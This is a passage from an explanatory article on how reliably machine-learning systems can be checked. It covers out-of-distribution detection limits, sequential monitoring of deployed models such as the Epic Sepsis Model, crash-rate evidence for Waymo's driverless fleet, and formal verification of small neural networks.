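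AUROC and FPR@95 do not reveal this problem because they do not depend on how common novel inputs are. During a sandstorm in which half the inputs were novel, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Pooling scores across many inputs can therefore work well for detecting a lasting change, but it does not help detect one strange object on the road.

Whether a 0.19% success rate is acceptable depends on what the system does after an alarm. If a car slows down slightly at every alarm, causing 1 unit of harm, and slowing down for a novel object prevents 1,000 units, then responding to an alarm prevents 1.9 units on average. That is more than the harm it causes, so the car should slow down. But a car that checked ten images a second would get about 1,800 false alarms an hour at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it would drive slowly all the time.

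### What the scores actually measure

Li and colleagues argue that confidence and distance scores measure the wrong thing, which is a more basic problem than low accuracy. A confidence score measures whether the model is unsure which of its known classes to choose, and a distance score measures whether the input's features are unlike those of the training examples. Neither measures the probability that the input comes from a different distribution, and better scoring formulas would not change that.

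A network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart did so with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its training had never required features that separate dogs from cats, so it produced nearly the same features for both. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

A model can be unsure about familiar kinds of images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects and fit more than one label, which makes a model unsure about them even though they come from the same collection as its training data. The scores barely separated these photographs from images of new classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Models were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about familiar images.

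Several common remedies failed in the researchers' tests. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "something else" class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, because they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters. Training a network to be unsure about a large set of outside images improved detection of unfamiliar images on most tests, but reduced accuracy on familiar objects in altered conditions by more than 10%. Ensembles and similar methods measure disagreement among plausible models, but the models come to agree as familiar data accumulate, and detection in the researchers' experiment got worse.

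Modelling p(x), the distribution of familiar inputs, isn't enough to detect unfamiliar ones, because how rare an input is among familiar inputs doesn't determine whether it is new. Suppose that familiar inputs are numbers scattered around 0 and unfamiliar ones are scattered around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs rates −2 and 2 as equally rare, yet only 2 is at all likely to be unfamiliar. To distinguish the two cases, a detector needs some information about the unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has beforehand.

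Larger models reduce the problem slowly. Li and colleagues gave a simple classifier labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar features, an advantage that no real detector has, and treated the errors it still made as unavoidable. For the largest model, pre-trained on images from across the internet, these errors came to more than 5% on a hard test. This result doesn't show that they are unavoidable, because the classifier could only draw straight boundaries and used only the last layer's features, so another method might find differences that it missed. Their experiments with dogs and striped textures don't depend on this estimate and are enough to show that a low alarm score is poor evidence that an input is familiar.

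### Unfamiliar and wrong are different things

A user mostly wants to know whether the answer is wrong. Familiarity is only a clue to that, and all four combinations occur:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary photograph of a cat | A patient whose symptoms fit two diseases |
| Unfamiliar input | A cartoon cat that the program still labels "cat" | An aeroplane shown to a program that knows only cats and dogs |

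Stopping for every unfamiliar input wastes the system's ability to cope with new conditions. One of Li and colleagues' results is open to this objection. They tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that uncertainty scores missed more than 95% of examples from a second collection, SNLI. But SNLI poses the same task, so the model may have answered many of those examples correctly, and its users would not have wanted an alarm for those.

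A detector built for novelty can also be worse at finding errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for spotting wrong answers by models that recognise human actions in video. It used the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. The plain highest class probability beat energy on three of four datasets, with 29.6 against 35.8 on one and 46.3 against 66.5 on another, and was about level with it on the fourth. This is probably because energy also reflects the overall size of the class scores, which matters less than the gap between the top two classes for judging which of them is right. But energy did better on one dataset at a threshold that kept 95% of right answers, where it let through 59% of the wrong ones, compared with 67% for the highest class probability.

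Liu and colleagues also found a warning sign more closely tied to error. Their models combined ordinary video with a record of motion between frames. The combined answer was less confident than the answer from one source alone much more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because the sources conflicted. A car with cameras and radar could use the same kind of warning sign.

Neither kind of score catches a concept shift, which changes the right answers but not the inputs.

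### When detection can be learned

Without further assumptions, no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone, because the same examples are compatible with many definitions of what counts as unfamiliar. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that this can remain true even if no input could be both familiar and unfamiliar, and even if the learner can request as many examples as it likes. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs can lie arbitrarily close together, so no finite set of examples can determine which side of the boundary a nearby point falls on.

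Detection becomes possible if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every possible familiar one. The detector then accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training example and rejects it otherwise, so it never accepts an unfamiliar input. It wrongly rejects familiar inputs that are far from every training example, but these become rarer as examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of known size, the developer can work out in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri obtained similar results without a minimum distance, if the frequency of either familiar or unfamiliar inputs varies smoothly from point to point.

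The numbers involved can still be impractically large. Dividing a square into cells, ten along each side, takes 100 cells. The same division in 20 dimensions takes 10²⁰, and image networks often use hundreds of features, each of which is a dimension. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do better in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar cases. The dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment were not clearly separated from the cats, at least in the features that the network had learned. A developer cannot check the distance to objects that nobody has encountered, so the assumption of separation has to come from knowledge of where the system will be used.

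### Detectors as one layer of protection

Safety engineers set a lower standard for a detector than the one used in these theorems. Hodge and colleagues treat it as one part of a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, alongside independent testing and a plan for responding to each alert. Many of the faults they want it to find are also easier to detect than the difference between dogs and cats. For example, a camera may start to produce blurred images, a sensor's mounting may work loose and vibrate, or one program may supply a temperature in Celsius to another that expects Fahrenheit. A detector that catches only such large changes is still useful.

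The value of an imperfect detector depends on the other checks in place. If it catches 40% of dangerous novel inputs and a second check catches 50%, together they catch 70%, provided the second check does as well on the inputs the first one missed as it does overall. Two scores computed from the same network share its blind spots, and Li and colleagues found that combining confidence with feature distance did not consistently beat using one of them alone. A radar check on a camera's result, or a map of where the system is permitted to drive, is more likely to catch inputs the first check missed. A developer should therefore measure the second check on the cases the first one misses, and claim only that figure in the safety case.

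## Noticing that a deployed system has got worse

A score for a single input can trigger the handover of that case, but to find out whether the whole system has got worse, somebody has to follow its decisions over time. At the University of Michigan's hospital, nurses were the first to notice a problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates how likely a patient is to develop sepsis in the next six hours. The hospital had set it to raise an alert at 6%. Within a month of the hospital's first Covid-19 admission, nurses were reporting a rise in alerts "at levels that felt untenable", as Karandeep Singh, who heads the hospital's committee on clinical AI, recalled in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The committee switched the alerts off in April 2020.

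Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between three weeks before the first Covid-19 case and three weeks after it, alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Part of this rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the patients who left had had an alert, the share would have reached only 14%, and the number of alerts would not have risen.

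Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct. Singh and his co-authors, who knew the wards well, called them spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, but the nurses' reports and the alert counts show only that alerts had become more frequent.

Extra work is easier to notice than a high error rate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a check of the same program on 38,455 hospital stays, in which it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were right. Hundreds of US hospitals had started using the program before anyone evaluated it independently, and clinicians could not judge its overall accuracy because they saw alerts one patient at a time.

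A slow decline is even harder to see. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives figures for a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss about one more case than it used to and wrongly flag about seven more of the 89 patients without sepsis. To notice a change of that size, a hospital has to count the model's errors and decide how many are too many.

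### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

Suppose a hospital tolerates errors in 1% of a program's decisions and tests every week whether the program made more errors than a 1% error rate can plausibly explain. Statisticians usually set such a significance test so that an acceptable system fails it 5% of the time. Over 52 independent weekly tests, the chance that an acceptable system sets off at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

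Pooling all the data since deployment and testing again after each new case delays false alarms but doesn't prevent them. The running error rate fluctuates around its true value, and by the law of the iterated logarithm, the gap between the two, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed limit. Anyone who keeps checking against such a limit is therefore certain to get a false alarm. The hospital could use a stricter significance level, such as 5% divided by 52 for each of 52 weekly tests, but then it must fix the number of tests in advance.

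### Betting that the system is failing

A newer approach treats monitoring as a gamble. Imagine someone who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, before each decision, that the system makes more errors than it should. Once the right answer is known, the wealth changes:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (loss − ε))

The loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision, ε is the tolerated error rate, and λ is the size of the bet. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest chance of a false alarm the user will accept. With α = 0.05, that threshold is 20.

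If the chance of an error is at most ε, then loss − ε is zero or negative on average. Each bet therefore multiplies the wealth by 1 or less on average, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20, and let p be the chance of ever getting there. The cases that reach 20 contribute at least 20 × p to the expected wealth, and the other cases can't offset this because the wealth never falls below zero. So 20 × p is at most 1, and p is at most 5%. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds for as long as the system runs, however often anyone checks the wealth.

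Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) state in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* that this guarantee assumes the chance of an error at every step, given everything that has happened so far, is at most ε. The cases need not be independent or come from one distribution. The bet may change from case to case, but the monitor must set it before receiving the right answer and keep it between 0 and 1/ε. If ε is 1%, a system that errs in 0.2% of cases by day and 3% at night violates the assumption, even if its average is below 1% because most cases arrive by day, so an alarm about it would not count as false.

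### How long the alarm takes

Suppose that the tolerated error rate is 1% and the true rate has risen to 3%. The bet that makes the wealth grow fastest is

λ = (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 2.02

Each error then triples the wealth, and each right decision reduces it by about 2%. On average, the logarithm of the wealth grows by

0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln 0.98 ≈ 0.013

per decision. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3, which takes roughly 230 labelled decisions, with about seven errors on the way. The average detection delay is somewhat longer, because the last error usually carries the wealth past 20. Bad luck for the system can shorten it a lot, since three errors among the first 17 decisions are enough.

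If the true rate is only 1.5%, the same bet loses. The logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.004 per decision, and the alarm may never come. A smaller bet does work, but slowly:

| Size of bet (λ) | Effect of an error | Effect of a right decision | Delay if the true rate is 3% | Delay if the true rate is 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.02 | Wealth × 3 | Wealth × 0.980 | About 230 decisions | May never raise an alarm |
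| 0.505 | Wealth × 1.5 | Wealth × 0.995 | About 410 decisions | About 2,740 decisions |

With the best bet in each case, detecting an error rate 0.5 percentage points above the tolerated rate takes 12 times as long as detecting one 2 points above it. The system makes about 41 errors before detection instead of seven.

Nobody knows the true error rate beforehand, but the monitor can put half its starting wealth on each bet and add up the results, so there is no need to guess. Either half can trigger the alarm by growing 40-fold instead of 20-fold. This takes only a little longer, about 280 decisions at an error rate of 3% and 3,370 at 1.5%.

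Stricter limits on false alarms also add relatively little delay. A hospital with 40 wards and a separate monitor for each, all with α = 0.05, could expect up to two false alarms over the life of the system. Dividing α by 40 limits the chance of any false alarm across the wards to 5%. This raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 800, but the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold, from about 230 decisions to about 510.

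A long period of good performance can delay the alarm much more. Suppose that the system errs in only 0.5% of its first 1,000 decisions and then gets worse. A monitor that always bets 2.02 will have lost nearly all its wealth by then, and needs about 1,350 further decisions to raise the alarm at an error rate of 3%. Timans and colleagues describe the worst-case delay as roughly proportional to

(ln(1/α) + T) / (λ × μ)

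where T is the number of decisions before the failure and μ is the excess over the tolerated rate. Their monitor reduces the problem by adjusting its bet to the errors it has seen:

λ = (m − ε) / (s² + (m − ε)²)

Here m and s² are the average and variance of past losses. The monitor bets nothing while m is below ε, so it loses nothing while the system appears to be working well. It never bets more than 1/(2ε). In the 3% example this rule settles on a bet of about 0.68, which takes about 340 decisions. The monitor can use a sliding window that discards old cases, although the researchers warn that a short window makes false alarms more likely.

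### Monitoring with many labels, few labels or none

Timans and colleagues tested their monitor on three changing streams of data, with a tolerated error rate of 10% and α = 0.1. In the first, a network for CIFAR-10 photographs had to flag pictures of house numbers, which became more common in steps. The second used satellite images taken in the five years after a land-use classifier's training data ended. The third came from a ship's gas turbine that was slowly wearing out. In the last two, an error meant the system's set of answers left out the right one.

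Each system used a cutoff, such as how uncertain it must be before it flags an image. The researchers monitored about a hundred possible cutoffs separately and repeated each test 50 times. They compared the betting monitor with a simple rule that raises an alarm as soon as the recent average error exceeds 10%.

| Stream | Average delay, simple rule | Cutoffs with too many false alarms, simple rule | Average delay, betting |
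|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers among photographs | 77 cases | 71% | 349 cases |
| Satellite images | 137 cases | 3% | 239 cases |
| Ship's turbine | 146 cases | 9% | 394 cases |

The betting monitor raised no false alarms in any of these tests, but it took about two to five times as long. The satellite test simulated one labelled image a day, so the average delay there was about eight months. On the turbine data, the betting monitor was much faster with the sliding window of 50 cases than without it, when it took 1,416 cases. When house numbers replaced all the photographs at once, the betting monitor took only 90 cases. Most of that was waiting time, because the researchers didn't let any monitor raise an alarm during the first 100 cases.

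These tests supplied the right answer after every case, which few real systems can do. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the need for labels by having a second model label most cases and using a few true labels to correct it. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate = rate according to the second model on unlabelled cases + (true rate − rate according to the second model) on labelled cases

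Suppose the second model flags 8% of 1,500 unlabelled answers as wrong. On 100 other answers with true labels, it flags nine as wrong, but 11 are. The estimate is 8% + (11% − 9%) = 10%. This correction makes the estimate right on average, however poor the second model is, provided the labelled answers are a random sample of the current stream. A good second model also makes the estimate steadier than one from the 100 labelled answers alone, so the alarm can come sooner. A poor one can delay the alarm, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

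In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per round. They introduced harder questions at round 200, and the average error since the start passed the permitted level at round 280. A monitor that used only the true labels raised the alarm at about round 530. The new method, which also used a second model's labels for the unlabelled cases, raised it at about round 500. Using GPT-4.1 as the second model made a larger difference, with the alarm coming at round 450 on average. This cut the delay after round 280 by about a third compared with using true labels alone.

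In another test, on increasingly noisy images, the error passed the permitted level at round 600. The new method raised an alarm at about round 760, and the labels-only monitor did so at about round 800. A third monitor, which used no labels, had raised no alarm by the end of the test. The researchers accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm in these tests, which is high for a hospital. A stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

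Their monitor also tests for something different from that of Timans and colleagues. It raises an alarm only when the average error since deployment exceeds the original error rate by a set margin. This avoids alarms about short bad spells, but a long good record delays the alarm about a new failure. If a system errs in 2% of cases for 1,000 rounds and in 10% after that, its overall average error takes another 600 rounds to pass 5%, even with perfect measurement.

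*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a three-step method that uses no true labels after deployment. D3M relies on underspecification, the fact that many versions of a model fit the training data about equally well.

1. During training, the last layer of the network learns a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. The system's normal answer is an average over this range.
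2. Before deployment, the developer draws many random sets of familiar cases. For each set, D3M samples a number of plausible versions of the model and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the normal answers.
3. In use, D3M does the same with a batch of new cases, and raises an alarm if the highest disagreement is larger than in, say, 95% of the familiar sets.

For example, suppose the highest disagreement was below 10% in 95% of the familiar sets. If one version then disagrees with the system on 12 of 100 new patients, D3M raises an alarm. D3M doesn't need the original training data at that point, which helps hospitals that may not keep patient records for this purpose.

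Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on heart-disease records from different hospitals, a remade CIFAR-10 test set, tissue slides, and hospital records for predicting death within 14 days. They report few false alarms on harmless shifts, and detection rates on harmful ones that are competitive with earlier methods. They also prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, but only under assumptions about how the data change and how the right answers relate to the inputs, which a user without labels cannot check. D3M also misses a concept shift, because the disagreement it measures depends only on the inputs.

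D3M's limit on false alarms is also weaker, because the 5% applies to each batch. A hospital that ran D3M every week would face the same problem as with weekly significance tests.

| Method | What it needs in use | What triggers an alarm | What the false-alarm limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timans and colleagues | A true label for every case it counts | Evidence that the current error rate is above the tolerated one | The whole deployment |
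| Zhang and colleagues | A few true labels, many unlabelled cases and a second model | Evidence that the average error since deployment is too high | The whole deployment |
| Nguyen and colleagues (D3M) | Unlabelled cases only | Unusual disagreement among plausible versions of the model | One batch, if the inputs have not changed |

A hospital that can get true labels for even one in 16 cases has a good reason to prefer one of the first two methods. It could also run D3M alongside for an early hint that it should collect more labels.

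### Late labels and labels that the system changes

The delays above are all measured in labelled decisions, so the real wait can be much longer. If a hospital checks a random one in 20 of its program's decisions, a delay of 230 labelled decisions means 4,600 decisions in total, including about 138 errors. A lender that learns only after a year whether borrowers repay will have made a year's worth of bad loans before the monitor receives its first evidence.

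Operators can spot some changes that may make a system worse before an error count shows any effect. In *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues cite a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate when its hospital data came from new records software. A hospital knows the date of such a change in advance and can recheck its models that day.

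Labels can also be misleading because people act on the system's output. Suppose a program flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment, and early antibiotics prevent half of those cases. The records will show 20 correct alerts and 80 false ones. The program will therefore look less accurate as the treatment becomes more effective. Timans and colleagues cite an argument that a useful model ought to change the world it predicts, so a distribution shift can be a sign of success.

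Monitoring can also overstate how much a system helps. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the Epic model identified 87% of high-risk cases overall, but 63% when the test used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with data from before they ordered a blood culture. The model was partly picking up what doctors had already noticed, so it should not get credit for every case it identified.

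Changes in record-keeping can have the same effect even when the patients haven't changed. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight after the US government introduced new billing codes. An error count based on those records would have jumped or fallen for reasons unrelated to the program.

One remedy is to run a model at first without showing its output to clinicians, as *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* suggests for new sites. The model can't influence the labels from that period. Once clinicians rely on the model, the hospital can get such labels only by withholding alerts for some patients, which is hard to justify if the alerts help.

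### Rare disasters

Counting errors cannot give a warning before the first error. In the betting method, the wealth grows only when the system makes a mistake. Suppose an operator tolerates one fatal error per million decisions and the true rate rises to ten per million. The best bet multiplies the wealth by ten at each death, and the alarm takes about 214,000 decisions, during which two people die on average. The method is statistically efficient, but it would be unacceptable as a safety measure.

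Operators can count more frequent events instead, such as hard braking or a driver taking over. This works only if those events become more common as the danger increases. Uber's car in Tempe did not brake as it approached the woman with the bicycle, so a count of hard braking would have missed the fault that killed her.

### Alarms that nobody acts on

An alarm is also useful only if someone reads it. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, which attributes this as much to the burden on staff as to the model. Those alerts were about patients, but people can also ignore alarms about the program itself. The trading firm Knight Capital, for example, left automated warnings unread before its losses in 2012. People are more likely to heed a monitor that raises few false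 alarms, which is a practical reason to accept some extra delay in detection.

Michigan had no sequential test, but its nurses could report the problem, and a committee had the authority to switch the alerts off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends that such a committee also tell clinicians what it has done about the problems they report. Even with a working monitor, responding to a fault can take longer than detecting it. Waymo decided to correct its school-bus fault 38 days after the first detected case.

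## How much evidence shows that a system is safe enough

A monitor that counts deaths can warn only after people have died, so anyone who builds a dangerous system wants evidence about its failure rate beforehand. The simplest evidence is a long test in which nothing goes wrong.

Let r be the number of failures per mile, and assume that failures occur independently and at a constant rate. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−rn). If this chance is 5% or less, a system with failure rate r would rarely produce a clean record, so a tester who gets one can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives

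n = ln 20 / r ≈ 3 / r

The rule applies to both hours and decisions. Showing that a program errs in fewer than one case in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error. The general formula for held-out tests would require about 1.5 million cases.

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove their safety. The US traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, so by the 3/r rule a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take more than 12 years to drive that far.

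A single death during testing raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would still have many deaths over a long enough distance, so showing its advantage requires comparing its death count with theirs. After about 6.4 billion miles, human drivers would have had 70 deaths and the fleet about 56, a gap just large enough to rule out luck. Roughly half of such fleets would have more than 56 deaths by then and would have to keep driving to show that they are safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

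### Where testing runs out

Aircraft software must meet much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a control program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and the 3/r rule requires about three times that long without any failure.

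Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of running. The faults left after each repair cause failures less often, so each takes longer to find than the one before.

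Systems that act rarely and that testers can run fast are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Testers would still need to know the right answer for each of about 400 million test inputs.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, accepts that quantifying reliability is unlikely to be practical in every case, but argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case. Because a number is not always available, standards are unlikely to require one, so a developer who merely follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

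Road deaths are just frequent enough to test for. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours, which is more frequent than the failure rates Butler and Finelli call "ultrareliability", those below one in 10 million hours. A large fleet can therefore collect the evidence, but only by carrying passengers on public roads before the evidence is complete.

### What driverless fleets have shown

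Waymo publishes by far the most evidence of any company that runs driverless cars in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance on the same kinds of street in those areas.

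The counts in this table are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals come from the standard calculation for rare events and treat the human rate as exactly known, which makes little difference because that rate is based on billions of miles.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo's cars | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
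| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covered 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was at intersections, where vehicle-to-vehicle crashes causing injury were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

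These are a company's figures about its own product. The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. It covers 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had to report even trivial contacts to the regulator, while human drivers often failed to report real crashes to the police. To allow for this difference, the researchers read every Waymo report and counted only crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

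The two comparisons use very different injury crash rates for human drivers, 3.77 per million miles in Waymo's and 1.49 in Teoh and colleagues'. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues left the human count unadjusted and removed minor incidents from Waymo's count. Even so, the two comparisons find almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 82% and 81%. Agreement between two methods with different weaknesses is better evidence than a narrower interval from either one. They agree less well on San Francisco, where Waymo reports a reduction of 90% and Teoh and colleagues' rates imply 76%.

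Critics also object to comparing Waymo's cars with average human driving, which includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues make this point themselves and add that a crash rate below the human one does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that it measures its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The objection is fair but probably doesn't change the result. If attentive drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, they would still have had about 29 over this distance, compared with three for Waymo's cars. Waymo also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent car models with human drivers.

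Empty cars are another source of bias. In the institute's data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes that set off airbags fell as much as injuries did.

There is still too little evidence to compare Waymo's rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND example, but the company says it has not driven enough to make this comparison and does not report fatal crashes separately. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, its cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. One fatal crash would be statistically significantly below six, but two would not, so a single crash could change the result.

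The comparison also covers only the places where Waymo drives. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that its cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo excludes freeways from both its own figures and the human ones, and none of its five cities gets much snow. These limits keep the comparison fair, but it provides no evidence about driving outside them.

Other fleets are harder to judge. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless service in October 2023. They could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published its mileage, and US law does not require companies to publish this figure.

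### What an average leaves out

Waymo pools its crash data across all software releases, because splitting the miles between releases would weaken the statistics. But each update changes the software that earlier miles tested, as when the August 2025 release changed how the cars behaved around school buses. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a new release needs about 14 million miles without one to show that it is better than human drivers. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so this takes only weeks. Showing that the release is as good as the fleet's past record would take about 271 million miles, as far as the fleet has ever driven. A release five times as dangerous as its predecessors would still have a 45% chance of driving the first 14 million miles without a serious crash. Waymo therefore relies on separate checks before each release, and describes the crash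 data as a later test of whether those checks work.

Moving to a new city or type of road changes the conditions a system faces, even if its software stays the same. In the institute's data, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but that rate was based on two crashes in just over half a million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The early figure was almost no evidence that the cars were dangerous, just as two months without a crash would have been almost no evidence that they were safe. Even with freeways excluded, the cars and the human drivers were probably using different streets, since roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less accounted for 48% of Waymo's crashes and 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

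An average crash rate also doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time. Human drivers make mistakes separately, whereas every car in a fleet may run the same program. One fleet might have three serious crashes a year at random, while another has none until a shared fault, which occurs once a century on average, causes 300 in a day. Both average three a year. But the second fleet has a 90% chance of going ten years without a serious crash, which would make its crash statistics look much better than the first fleet's.

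The 3/r rule still applies to shared faults, but it should count the events that trigger them instead of miles. If a city-wide power cut disrupts every car at once, 1,000 cars going through it are closer to one test than to 1,000. Showing from experience that fewer than one power cut in 100 leads to a fleet-wide failure would take about 300 power cuts.

### What a mathematical proof covers

Testing checks inputs one at a time, while formal verification of a neural network proves a statement about every input in a set, usually that the network gives the same answer for all of them. The proof has no sampling error and covers inputs that nobody has tried.

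A very small network is enough to show how this works. It takes two sensor readings, a and b, and has two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, a + b − 1)

h₂ = max(0, a − b)

score = 2h₁ − h₂

The network reports an obstacle if the score is above zero. For the readings a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, h₁ is 0.7, h₂ is 0.1 and the score is 1.3. A developer wants to prove that the answer stays the same if noise changes each reading by up to 0.1.

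1. Over the whole set, a lies between 0.8 and 1.0, and b between 0.7 and 0.9.
2. The sum a + b is at least 1.5, so h₁ is at least 0.5.
3. The difference a − b is at most 0.3, so h₂ is at most 0.3.
4. The score is therefore at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the network reports an obstacle for every pair of readings in the set.

The true minimum is 0.9. The bound is lower because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and no single pair of readings produces both. For a larger set, with noise of up to 0.25, the same method gives a lower bound of −0.2 and cannot prove that the network is right, although it is right everywhere in the set.

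An exact method avoids the problem by handling each unit's on and off cases separately. With n units that could be either, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, about a billion for 30 units and far too many to list for 300. Practical tools rule out most combinations without examining them. In 2017, the tool Reluplex proved properties of 300-unit networks meant to help aircraft avoid collisions. By the mid-2020s, the best tools could handle some image networks with millions of adjustable numbers, though usually only for tiny changes in brightness. These networks are still thousands of times smaller than a large language model.

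The main obstacle to proving that a car will detect every pedestrian is stating the theorem, not the size of the problem. The theorem requires a definition, in terms of pixel values, of the set of all images that show a pedestrian. An exact definition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary.

The sets that developers can write down are too small. The set of all images within two brightness levels of a photograph contains a vast number of images, but they all show the same person in the same place. If the person moves a few pixels to the left, many pixels change by far more than two levels, and the new image is outside the set. Allowing changes that large to any pixel would add images in which the person has disappeared, for which the network should give a different answer. A developer could instead define the set as everything a simulator can draw,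 but the proof would then cover only simulated pedestrians.

Proofs are more useful where the inputs are physical quantities, because an engineer can specify exactly which situations a proof covers. For an aircraft system, this might be every case in which the other aircraft is at least ten kilometres away and moving off. For a car's planner, it might be every case in which an unidentified object is within two metres of the lane. Trying to prove that the car always slows down in that situation would have exposed the rule that made Uber's software ignore such objects, but a proof would not have shown that the sensors put the object in the right place.

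### The safety case

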